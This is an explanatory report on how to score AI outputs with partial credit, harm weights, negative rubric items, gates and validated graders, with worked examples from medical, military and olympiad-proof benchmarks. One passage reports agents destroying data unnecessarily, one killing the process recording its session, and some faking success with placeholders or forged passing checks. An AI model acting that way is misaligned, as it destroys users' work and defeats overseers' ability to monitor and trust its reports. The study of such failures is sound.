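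Veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners rated 4,986 claims, with three raters per claim. They agreed less on harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.462) than on whether the passages supported a claim (0.623). The best AI models' ratings had rank correlations with the experts' combined ratings of 0.76 for harm and 0.78 for support. The correlation for harm can be this high despite the experts' disagreement because combining three ratings, and adjusting for how each person used the scale, removes some of the noise.

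A rank correlation can also be high when a model's ratings are consistently higher or lower than the experts', and the exponent magnifies that difference. The experts mostly used scores from 2 to 4, whereas the models gave 4 most often and used 5 too little. If a model rated the dose in the example 4 instead of 5, the answer's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.31. Detailed definitions of the levels help, since Gemini 3.6 Flash's correlation with the experts on harm fell from 0.73 to 0.66 when the researchers removed the definitions from the instructions.

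It is less clear that the harm ratings improve the final score. The researchers compared VetScore with a version that left the ratings out, using the experts' harm-weighted scores as the standard. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the ratings lowered the correlation from 0.77 to 0.76 for scores normalized within each passage, but raised it from 0.67 to 0.74 for unnormalized scores, which add up the weights of all the unsupported claims.

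Kartáč and colleagues explain that normalizing removes the size of the potential harm, so the score depends mostly on whether the claims are supported. A passage whose only claim is an unsupported publication year scores 0, and so does one whose only claim is an unsupported dose. Without normalization, the penalties are 1 for the year and 49.6 for the dose, which would be more useful to a vet deciding which passage to check first.

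Neither version penalizes a missing claim. An answer that recommends a drug and leaves out a dangerous interaction can score 1.

### Negative items on a marking scheme

A marking scheme can cover omissions by listing what the work should contain, and it can also list specific mistakes that lose points. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does both for military planning. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a mission analysis, which states the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for ten such crises and gave each one of five weights.

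| Kind of item | Points |
|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 |
| Important | +5 |
| Slightly important | +2 |
| Detrimental | −5 |
| Critically detrimental | −9 |

One critically detrimental mistake is to treat an attribution that the intelligence summary holds with moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. The score is

S = (points for satisfied positive items − points for mistakes made) / (all positive points).

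With three positive items worth 9, 5 and 2 and one mistake worth −9, a brief that satisfies the first two items and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. One that satisfies all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. One that satisfies none of them and makes the mistake scores −9/16, or −0.56. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave negative scores as they are, because raising them to zero would give that last brief the same score as a blank page.

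They define a critically detrimental mistake as one that partial credit must not offset, but their formula lets partial credit offset it. Their item counts imply an average of about 720 positive points per crisis, so one such mistake lowers the score by little more than 0.01, the same as missing one critically important item. A brief that made every listed mistake and earned no positive points would score about −0.15. The weights also barely changed the ranking of the 20 AI systems tested, which correlated at 0.99 with the ranking by unweighted share of items correct.

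For this reason, the number of mistakes is worth reporting separately, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do. In the main comparison, models made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest (3.1) but came fifth on the weighted score.

The AI grader was least reliable on the items that matter most for safety. Four trained military planners graded a sample of its verdicts. Its agreement with their majority, measured by kappa, was 0.49 on critically important items, 0.37 on detrimental ones and 0.21 on critically detrimental ones. The last group had only 22 verdicts. The figures imply that the grader found the mistake in ten of them and the planners found it in two.

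The wording of the negative items was part of the problem. "Pass" on a negative item meant that the brief had made the mistake, which is easy to misread as the opposite. After the planners' study, the researchers corrected 13 negative items that were worded the other way, so agreement may now be better than these figures.

HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions that OpenAI released in 2025, works in much the same way. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a conversation can score below zero and that only the average over all conversations has to lie between 0 and 1. If one answer scores 0.8 and another −0.4, the average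 is 0.2. Raising the negative score to zero before averaging would give 0.4, the same as if the second answer had been unhelpful but harmless.

HealthBench's instructions to its AI grader, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, include a warning that the grader should answer "false" on a negative criterion when a good response avoids the undesirable behavior. The criteria themselves can also be faulty. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found some with the wrong sign. In one case, a physician wanted to turn a criterion worth +7 into a penalty because patients who stop an antidepressant on their own risk withdrawal and relapse.

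Other criteria counted the same behavior twice. For a question about leg cramps, two criteria gave 9 and 10 points for advising the user to seek care in certain circumstances, and two more deducted 9 and 10 points for failing to give that advice. An answer without the advice misses 19 points and loses another 19. The designers may have wanted the omission to count double, but a reader couldn't tell from the four weights alone that it does.

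A newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses real tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, with criteria that three or more physicians wrote and revised together. It keeps the range of −10 to +10 but subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. An answer of 4,000 characters therefore loses 5.9 points, which should discourage answers that mention everything to meet more of the positive criteria.

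### The case for a gate

If a grading scheme adds points for good work and subtracts points for harmful errors, enough good work can offset the harm. An overseer who finds that unacceptable at any ratio needs a gate, which is a rule that fails an output for a harmful error regardless of its other points.

The best evidence for weighting agents' errors by harm comes from the safety audit by Rahman and colleagues, which covered 2,518 runs. An AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions. None of them was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). One agent deleted the packages installed in its environment. Another killed the process that was recording its session, and the automatic check still marked the task as solved.

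Ordinary step labels would have missed most of these actions, because human annotators had marked 54% of them as correct, which the study's definition of an error allows. A simple search for suspicious commands would have missed 77%. A gate therefore needs a separate check of the whole run.

Reading the runs also showed that some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic test to expose it. Fabrication is another candidate for a gate because it makes the rest of the agent's report hard to trust.

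Few solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action. One AI judge found 3 such runs, and another found 14. The published counts imply about 1,150 solved runs in total, so the rate is somewhere between 0.3% and 1.2%.

### What a gate costs

When the failure is rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of runs contain a destructive action, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 runs, it flags 95 of the 100 destructive ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A gate that relied on it would give 293 runs a score of zero, about two thirds of which contained no destructive action.

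Real graders may be much worse than this. In the planners' study, the AI grader reported a critically detrimental mistake ten times, and the human majority disagreed with eight of those reports. With a gate on those items, any one of the eight would have reduced a brief's score to zero, whereas the weighted formula subtracts at most about 0.01 for each. When GPT-5.5 checked software-engineering runs for mistakes of any kind, 39% of the runs it flagged had none.

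AI graders can also fail to apply a gate. For one set of translations that Almaghout and colleagues studied, graders had to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variant. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators applied the rule consistently, with agreement above 0.90. A simple, visible gate was far easier for them to apply than a count of minor errors. The AI models had the same instruction but gave these translations high marks because they were accurate, so their agreement with the humans was negative.

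A gate also gives the same score to every run it catches. An agent that deletes one recoverable file by mistake and an agent that wipes a database can both get zero, if the rule is broad enough to cover both. Once an agent has triggered the gate, destroying something else in the same run doesn't lower its score any further.

A narrow trigger for the gate reduces some of these drawbacks. Rahman and colleagues' audit recorded whether each action was necessary and whether it was reversible, and a gate could set the score to zero only when an action was neither. Few runs would then be caught, so a person could confirm each case before the zero stands. The overseer can also keep each run's score from before the gate and its list of failures, to tell the zeroed runs apart.

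*ClinConsensus* uses a different kind of gate. Each medical case has 30 criteria, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets a minimum number that physicians helped set. This stops a model from accumulating credit through many weak answers. However, a thorough answer with one dangerous instruction could still meet the minimum, so this gate doesn't replace one based on harm.

### The sales run under each device

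Here is how each device scores the sales run and the second agent's run, which had four small errors and no serious ones.

With MQM's deductions, the first run loses 5 points for the exchange rates, 5 for the deletion and 1 for the typo, for a total of 11. The second loses 4.

Normalizing the weights requires a harm score for each step. The scores below are one reasonable choice, with VetScore's exponent. They assume that step 8 of the second run also handles the raw data, but safely.

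| Step | Harm if wrong | Weight | First run valid | Second run valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the data | 3 | 14.4 | yes | yes |
| 2. Clean the data | 3 | 14.4 | yes | yes |
| 3. Convert currencies | 4 | 28.9 | no | yes |
| 4. Compute totals | 4 | 28.9 | yes | yes |
| 5. Compute growth rates | 4 | 28.9 | yes | yes |
| 6. Draw charts | 2 | 5.4 | yes | no |
| 7. Check staffing | 3 | 14.4 | yes | no |
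| 8. Handle the raw data | 5 | 49.6 | no | yes |
| 9. Make a recommendation | 4 | 28.9 | yes | no |
| 10. Format the report | 1 | 1.0 | no | no |

These are the results at face value, without counting inherited errors:

| Device | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fixed deductions | −11 | −4 |
| Normalized harm weights | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gate on irreversible harm, no weights | 0 | 0.60 |

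All three methods rank the second run above the first, reversing the unweighted ranking. The normalized weights lower the first run's score by only 0.07, because the correct steps have large weights too. If inherited errors count as well, the first run's score drops to 0.20.

The normalized weights also penalize the second run harshly. More than half of its lost score comes from step 9, where the agent made the right recommendation but gave a wrong page reference. The step has a high weight because a wrong recommendation could do a lot of harm. Scoring the recommendation and the reference as separate claims would fix this, as would weighting by the severity of the actual error.

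Fixed deductions handle the page reference well but have no class above "major", so they deduct as much for using the wrong exchange rates as for destroying the only copy of the data. A harmless run with 12 typos would lose 12 points and rank below the run that destroyed the data. The gate prevents this as long as the grader notices the deletion. A grader who mistakes step 8 for routine cleanup would give the first run, which destroyed the data, 0.80 instead of 0, and it would again rank above the second.

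## Using a marking scheme to give partial credit for proofs

Proofs are the best-studied case of partial credit for AI work, for two reasons. A grader only has to judge how an error affects the argument, since an error in a proof can't delete a file or harm a patient. Mathematical competitions have also marked flawed proofs for many years, and they publish problems with full solutions to mark against.

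Most studies use the International Mathematical Olympiad's scale of 0 to 7 points per problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* divides it into four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) and fully correct (7). The step from 3 to 4 therefore means more than the step from 4 to 5, although both count equally when scores are averaged.

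### How a scheme works

The study follows advice from Evan Chen, who writes marking schemes for the USEMO, an American olympiad. A scheme has three lists: checkpoints that earn points, observations that earn nothing, and deductions. Several of the rules for using them prevent double counting:

- At least 4 of the 7 points go to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work.
- Each valid route gets its own chain of checkpoints. The grader scores the best chain and never adds points from two chains.
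- If two items fill the same gap in the argument, only the larger one counts.
- A deduction is a flat 1 or 2 points, or a cap on the total. Only the largest one applies, so a flaw can't trigger several.
- Slips in notation or arithmetic cost nothing unless they break the argument.

One of the study's examples is a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad about a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k with real coefficients that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The official solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction.

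| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Remove one root at a time to get n polynomials, and show that two of them have a zero coefficient in the same place | 2 |
| Deduce that P without both of those roots has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove the lemma (a supporting result) that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2, or 1 if partial |

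The scheme caps the total at 6 if the student doesn't justify the reduction, at 5 if the lemma is flawed, and at 3 if the proof stops after the second checkpoint. The grader deducts 1 point for a minor gap. Quoting theorems or working through examples earns no points.

Now suppose a student handles the first two checkpoints correctly. The student writes the two roots as −r₁ and −r₂, and the coefficients of the remaining polynomial as b. The two zero coefficients then give

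r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0.

Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)bₘ = 0. The student concludes that bₘ is zero, and therefore bₘ₋₁ too, but forgets to say that r₁ and r₂ are different. The proof ends with the sentence "By Rolle's theorem, this polynomial can't have only real roots."

Rolle's theorem is the right tool because it implies that the derivatives of a polynomial with distinct real roots also have distinct real roots, whereas differentiating this polynomial enough times produces a double root at zero. But the student only names the theorem, so the lemma earns no points. The checkpoints give 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5 points, and the minor gap reduces the mark to 4. The cap for a flawed lemma has no effect, because the proof has already lost those points.

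A more generous grader might give 1 point for naming the right theorem, for a subtotal of 6. The cap and the minor deduction would each lower that to 5, and under the rule against combining deductions, the grader can't apply both to reach 4. A grader who accepts the last sentence as a proof of the lemma would give 7 − 1 = 6. The mark therefore ranges from 4 to 6, depending on how the grader reads one sentence.

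Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use the scale more coarsely in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. The general guidelines for their AI grader, ProofAutoGrader, describe only the marks 7, 6, 1 and 0, and they rule out a 6 if the proof of a major component is missing. The student would probably get 1, unless the guidelines for this problem overrode the general ones.

### Schemes written by a model

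Two of the caps in the olympiad scheme are redundant, because the missing checkpoints already lower the mark at least as much. The cap of 5 seems to cancel the point for a partial proof of the lemma if the rest of the proof is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model, wrote this scheme and all the others in ProofBench, the dataset the study introduced.

ProofBench has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, and 435 proofs by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. To choose a model to write the marking schemes, the researchers had two experts rate sample schemes from 0 to 3. The experts preferred Gemini's to o3's, and giving Gemini examples of human schemes didn't improve its schemes. In the second round, both experts gave at least a 2, meaning "mostly correct", to 35 of 36 schemes. By their evaluations, about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset were reasonable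 and of high quality.

Their main complaint was that many schemes gave partial credit for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or indicating why it mattered. This is a particular problem with AI work, because a language model can easily list relevant theorems for a problem it can't solve. Several schemes also deducted points for small calculation errors, which the instructions prohibited.

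The experts also found that partial credit followed the official solution too closely. On one USEMO problem, the AI-written schemes gave points for steps of the official solution, while Chen's scheme gave points based on how strong a bound the student had proved. A student who proves a weaker bound by another method gets credit under Chen's scheme but may get none under the AI's. The experts suggested listing the points for each bound, for example 4 for the full bound and 2 for a weaker one. When they graded the proofs in ProofBench, they used the schemes as a reference and gave credit for valid alternatives.

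How strictly an AI grader should follow a marking scheme seems to depend on the model. In the same study, o3 was most accurate when it was allowed to match other valid methods to equivalent checkpoints. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme strictly, which made them less generous.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, tried two marking schemes together on calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. An AI grader marked each answer once with a fixed list of required steps and common errors and once with a flexible scheme that allowed for unusual approaches, then kept the higher mark. On the four quizzes in this test, this method came closer to the teaching assistants' marks than either scheme alone.

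This remedy may not work for proofs. Keeping the higher of two marks raises scores even if the second scheme adds nothing new. If an answer deserves 3 and each scheme independently gives it 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, the higher mark averages 3.44. That helps if the grader is too harsh, and Yu and colleagues' grader gave 0.40 points less than the teaching assistants on average. But AI graders of proofs are often too generous, and the rule would make those graders worse. Averaging the two marks would avoid the upward bias, but the researchers didn't test it.

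### How closely experts agree

We can't expect an AI grader to match experts better than they match one another. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians, who then graded AI answers to their own problems from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). As a check, several people graded answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, two annotators marked each of the 48 olympiad solutions in the Trojan-Bench dataset. Experts double-marked 41% of the proofs in ProofBench.

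| Dataset | Scale | Same mark | Within one point | Within one point, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMProofBench | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% | 62.5% |
| Trojan-Bench | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% | 34% |
| ProofBench | 0 to 7 | not given | 87.5% | 34% |

The last column shows how often two graders would come within one point of each other if they picked every mark at random with equal probability. Coming within one point is a weak test on a scale with only four marks. On Trojan-Bench, the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, which is good agreement, but the two annotators gave different marks to about four proofs in ten.

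In Schmitt and colleagues' comparisons, experts agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. If both graders report faulty logic equally often, they would agree at least half the time by chance, so the kappa for this label is at most about 0.33. Deductions for particular kinds of flaw therefore rely on a judgment that experts make inconsistently.

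Graders disagreed partly because some knew the field better than others. The second grader of a proof sometimes didn't know that a result the AI cited was real and applicable, and so marked a sound argument as wrong. The author of the problem is less likely to make that mistake.

### How well ProofGrader marks

ProofGrader, the AI grader built with ProofBench, runs o3 five times on each proof and takes the median mark. It gets the official solution and the same marking scheme as the experts, and the researchers measured how much each helped.

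| What o3 received | Average error (points) | Within one point of experts | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Official solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% | +0.01 |

The marking scheme helped more than the official solution did, and repeating the grading added little. For comparison, giving every proof a 0 would have produced an average error of about 2.4, based on the published average marks. GPT-4o, an older model, did worse when it had only the problem and the proof, with an average error of 3.0.

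ProofGrader's marks were within one point of the experts' marks about ten percentage points less often than the experts' marks were within one point of each other. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because ProofGrader was measured against marks that the experts had settled by discussion, and because the experts could consult an AI-generated judgment while marking, which may have moved their marks closer to an AI's.

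Without the solution and marking scheme, o3 was worst at grading weak proofs, scoring those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. It gave 7 points to one proof of a Putnam problem and called it essentially correct. With the solution and marking scheme, it identified that a key inequality fails in some cases and gave the same proof 1 point.

The exact scheme matters as well. When Gemini wrote a new set of schemes from the same instructions, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. The experts' marks depend partly on the scheme they used, so two teams that write separate schemes for the same problem should expect their marks to differ even if both grade carefully.

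Average error also depends on which proofs are in the test. ProofGrader's average error was only 0.43 on proofs by two small models, but about 70% of those proofs deserved a 0. Giving all of them a 0 would have produced an average error of about 0.85, so much of the apparent improvement comes from these proofs being easier to grade.

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. It gave too much credit to proofs that had the expected sections and technical vocabulary but relied on a false central claim. Sometimes it treated a fatal error as a missing detail, as in a proof that depended on an expression never being negative when simple counterexamples show that it can be. At other times it penalized trivial slips too heavily. One sound geometry proof mislabeled a point, and ProofGrader treated every later step involving that point as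 unproved.

ProofGrader was still useful for choosing among attempts, even though its marks were often off by a point. The researchers had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different graders to pick the best one. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for always picking the best proof. A version of o3 that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, because it couldn't distinguish a proof worth 5 points from one worth 7. Partial credit accounted for most of the difference between the two graders.

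### Proofs with planted errors

The errors in ProofBench were made by models, but researchers planted the errors in Trojan-Bench. They took the official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, picked a target mark at random, and added errors that would reduce the score to that mark under the marking scheme. An error in a foundational step also lost points at later checkpoints. The most common types were logical gaps (35%), misapplied theorems (23%) and conceptual errors (16%). The rest were mainly small slips and incomplete explanations, and a few solutions had no error.

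This design shows which flaw a grader missed. It also makes bad proofs look unusually good, since the text around each error comes from a correct solution. That may be why Qwen3.5-27B had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench but only about 0.3 on Trojan-Bench, although the settings weren't identical.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* tested 20 AI models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. With the official solution and the marking scheme, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest weighted kappa, 0.69, when its marks were averaged over 16 attempts. That is just below the 0.70 the researchers treat as a minimum for automated scoring, and further below the experts' 0.76. Without them, the best result was 0.53. Nearly all the models gave marks that were too high when they had the scheme. The leading models released since then may do better.

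### When a scheme makes a grader worse

Three of the weaker graders agreed more closely with the experts when they had neither the scheme nor the official solution. This table gives the average weighted kappa of single attempts.

| Grader | Without solution and scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
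| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.40 | 0.63 |

A marking scheme can make grading less accurate, as it did for one proof that the experts gave 0. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 listed six major problems, starting with a misunderstanding of the graph the argument relied on, and gave an average of 0.7 points. With the scheme, it gave the proof 7 in all 16 attempts and called the same graph "a viable reformulation".

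According to the researchers, a scheme divides grading into separate questions, such as whether the student used a certain theorem. A wrong proof that follows the right outline contains all the expected words, so a weak grader that matches words to items in the scheme will award the points. Without a scheme, the same grader has to judge the proof as a whole and give it one mark. They think stronger graders such as GPT-5 trace an early error through the rest of the argument even with a scheme, and that the scheme helps them decide how much credit the rest deserves.

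The contrast between strong and weak graders isn't absolute. Gemini 3 Pro is a strong model, but in the Hall's theorem case described earlier, it added up separate items and gave an average of 5.25 points to a proof worth 0. The smaller differences in the table could also be due to chance, as they come from 48 solutions to six problems. And the scheme raised the ordinary correlation between GPT-5 Mini's marks and the experts' marks from 0.46 to 0.52, although its marks with the scheme were about 1.5 points too high on average.

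### Arguing for every mark

Asking a grader for its mark several times doesn't help much if it keeps making the same mistake. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions. MABGrader, which the Trojan-Bench researchers designed, makes the model consider marks it wouldn't have chosen:

1. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the strongest case it can for giving the proof that mark.
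2. In a separate call, the model rates one of these cases for fairness from 1 to 5, and a program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1.
3. A formula picks the next case to rate, and the process continues until there have been 16 ratings.
4. The ratings determine the final mark.

The formula comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In round t, it selects the mark g with the highest value of

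m + c√(2 ln t / N),

where m is the average rating so far of the case for g, and N is the number of times the model has rated it. The second term favors cases with few ratings, and c, set to 0.25, controls how strongly.

The researchers compared MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 gradings that used ProofGrader's instructions. MABGrader raised weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 with Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 with Qwen3.5-27B, but kappa stayed at 0.66 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the improvement seems to come from writing and rating a case for every mark. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating each of the eight cases five times gave nearly the same kappa (0.56), so the formula's main benefit is that it needs 16 ratings instead of 40.

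Some of the gain may also come from strictness. MABGrader breaks ties by choosing the lower mark, and in one example this rule alone led it to give a 5, as the experts did, instead of a 7. With Qwen3.5-27B, marks went from 1.9 points too high on average to 1.0 point too low. The researchers chose the value of c using the same 48 solutions, so MABGrader may do somewhat worse on new proofs.

### Why accurate averages can hide wrong marks

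Luong and colleagues use ProofAutoGrader on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems for comparing how well AI models write proofs. They report a correlation of 0.96 between the average marks ProofAutoGrader gave to models and the averages from human experts. This is strong evidence that ProofAutoGrader can rank models, but much weaker evidence that it can mark a single proof accurately.

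Suppose each model writes 30 proofs, and the grader's errors on single proofs are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over 30 proofs reduces the standard deviation to 2/√30, or about 0.37. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation between the true and measured averages is

√(1.3² / (1.3² + 0.37²)) ≈ 0.96.

A grader could therefore often be off by 2 points on a seven-point scale and still reach 0.96.

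Trojan-Bench used ProofAutoGrader's instructions with four other models and measured agreement on single proofs. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. These results don't contradict those of Luong and colleagues, who used different models and proofs. But they show why someone who wants to accept a proof, or reward a model for it, needs to test the grader on individual proofs.

### What machine-checked proof changes

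If a proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is valid. This now works for very long proofs. In "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

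ProofBench focused on ordinary written proofs partly because automatic translation into formal languages was unreliable. Translation is much more reliable now, but it can still hide flaws in the original proof. If an agent repairs a gap while translating, the formal proof will pass anyway, so the grader needs a list of the repairs to mark the original. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem.

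A proof checker can't be used to decide how much a failed attempt is worth. Lean lets an author put a placeholder where a step is missing and can confirm that everything else follows. If the student in the olympiad example had worked this way and filled the small gap about r₁ and r₂, Lean would have confirmed that only the lemma was missing, but not whether the lemma deserved 2 points or 6.

Counting placeholders doesn't solve this, because a single placeholder can contain the whole difficulty of the problem. An attempt that is only a placeholder for the theorem has just one gap. A person or model still has to choose the checkpoints and assign points to them, and the checker can then verify which checkpoints the attempt has proved.

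## Checking a grader before relying on it

An overseer can run the same five tests on human and AI graders before using their scores. The right-hand column gives the result on each test that should rule a grader out.

| Test | Stop if |
|---|---|
| 1. Two people and the grader mark the same sample independently | The two people disagree so often that they offer no standard to match, or the grader agrees with them clearly less than they agree with each other |
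| 2. Plant known errors in sound work | The grader misses a type of error that should sink the work, or flags untouched copies nearly as often |
| 3. Measure agreement separately for low, middling and high scores | In the band where the decisions fall, its typical error exceeds the differences it has to detect |
| 4. Measure the direction of its errors for each system and kind of output | Its bias differs between the systems by as much as their scores do |
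| 5. Repeat the real decision with the grader's scores | It changes more decisions than a second human marker would, or passes work that has to fail |

A grader that fails the check can be retested with new instructions, but the retest needs a fresh sample. Instructions written to fix the mistakes in one sample will make the grader look more accurate on that sample than it is on other outputs.

### Marking a sample twice

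The markers shouldn't see one another's marks, and the overseer should calculate agreement for each question as well as overall. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) did this for 20 university exam scripts and flagged every question with a weighted kappa below 0.41. Two questions were flagged, with kappas of 0.26 and 0.15.

Twenty scripts is a small sample. If two markers agree on 11 of 20, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. Exact agreement is worth checking as well as kappa. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had a weighted kappa of 0.81 on school mathematics but gave the same mark as the human raters only 54% of the time.

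An AI grader should also mark the sample twice. If it picks the better of two outputs, the second round should show them in the opposite order.

### Planting errors

For the second test, the overseer takes work that experts consider sound, adds one known error to some copies, and mixes them with untouched copies. A low mark isn't enough to show that the grader found the error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counts a grader's explanation as correct only if it names the planted error, so a general remark or a complaint about something else doesn't count.

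The results need to be broken down by type of error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in runs by clinical agents. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% and a rule-based checker caught 71%; together they caught 97%.

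A check of a grader should test for omissions separately from false statements. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), AI judges found most of the false statements that researchers had planted in radiology reports, but they undercounted missing findings whenever a report left out more than one.

Even a grader that catches all 30 planted errors of one type could miss about 10% of such errors in general.

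### Why the middle of the scale is hardest

Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, compared graders on 152 high-school students' answers to two biology questions, about why smoking and anemia make exercise harder. The marking scheme had ten yes-or-no items. One expert's marks served as the standard, and the researchers counted the items on which each grader differed from the expert. The three large AI models saw ten marked examples per item, while a smaller model trained on answers from 669 other students. These are the average differences on the smoking question:

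| Expert's score | Second human | Small trained model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.43 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 almost never disagreed with the expert about a perfect answer, but it disagreed on about three items out of ten when the answer deserved a 6. The second human disagreed with the expert on less than one item at every score. Total scores can be closer than these counts suggest, because a wrongly credited item cancels a missed one.

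The GPT models showed the same pattern on the anemia question, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not. It differed from the expert on 5.6 items for answers worth 0 and on 2.2 items for perfect answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues conclude that all the AI models did well at both ends of the scale, but their results for Claude on that question contradict this. They took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage.

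One might suspect that mixed answers simply give a grader two ways to go wrong. Suppose it misses an item that is present with probability m and credits an absent one with probability f. For an answer with k of the ten items, the expected number of differences is

km + (10 − k)f,

which is a straight line from one end of the scale to the other. For GPT-5.2 on the smoking question, that line predicts 0.49 differences at a score of 6, and the real figure was 2.96. Even if some items are harder than others, fixed error rates could produce at most 1.19, the sum of the two ends. The same items must therefore be harder to judge in a partly correct answer, probably because the student has touched on an idea without quite stating it. An answer worth 0 usually has much less to interpret.

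Grading is also harder on finer scales. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 72B on sorting short science answers into two categories and then into five. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and kappa from 0.51 to 0.34.

People also have trouble grading middling answers. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four instructors marked 20 physics answers. On the middling ones, their agreement was only 0.28 (where 1 is perfect) with a general marking scheme but 0.89 with a checklist. Part of any drop in agreement on middling answers is statistical, because measures like this fall when all the answers being compared are about equally good. Average error is safer for comparing quality bands.

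### A bias that reverses a ranking

Graders can be too generous or too harsh. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 marked Physics Olympiad papers and a university exam, and gave too much credit, especially for written explanations. Its marks for explanations were too high by 13% of the maximum mark in the first round, and by 4% after the researchers revised the instructions.

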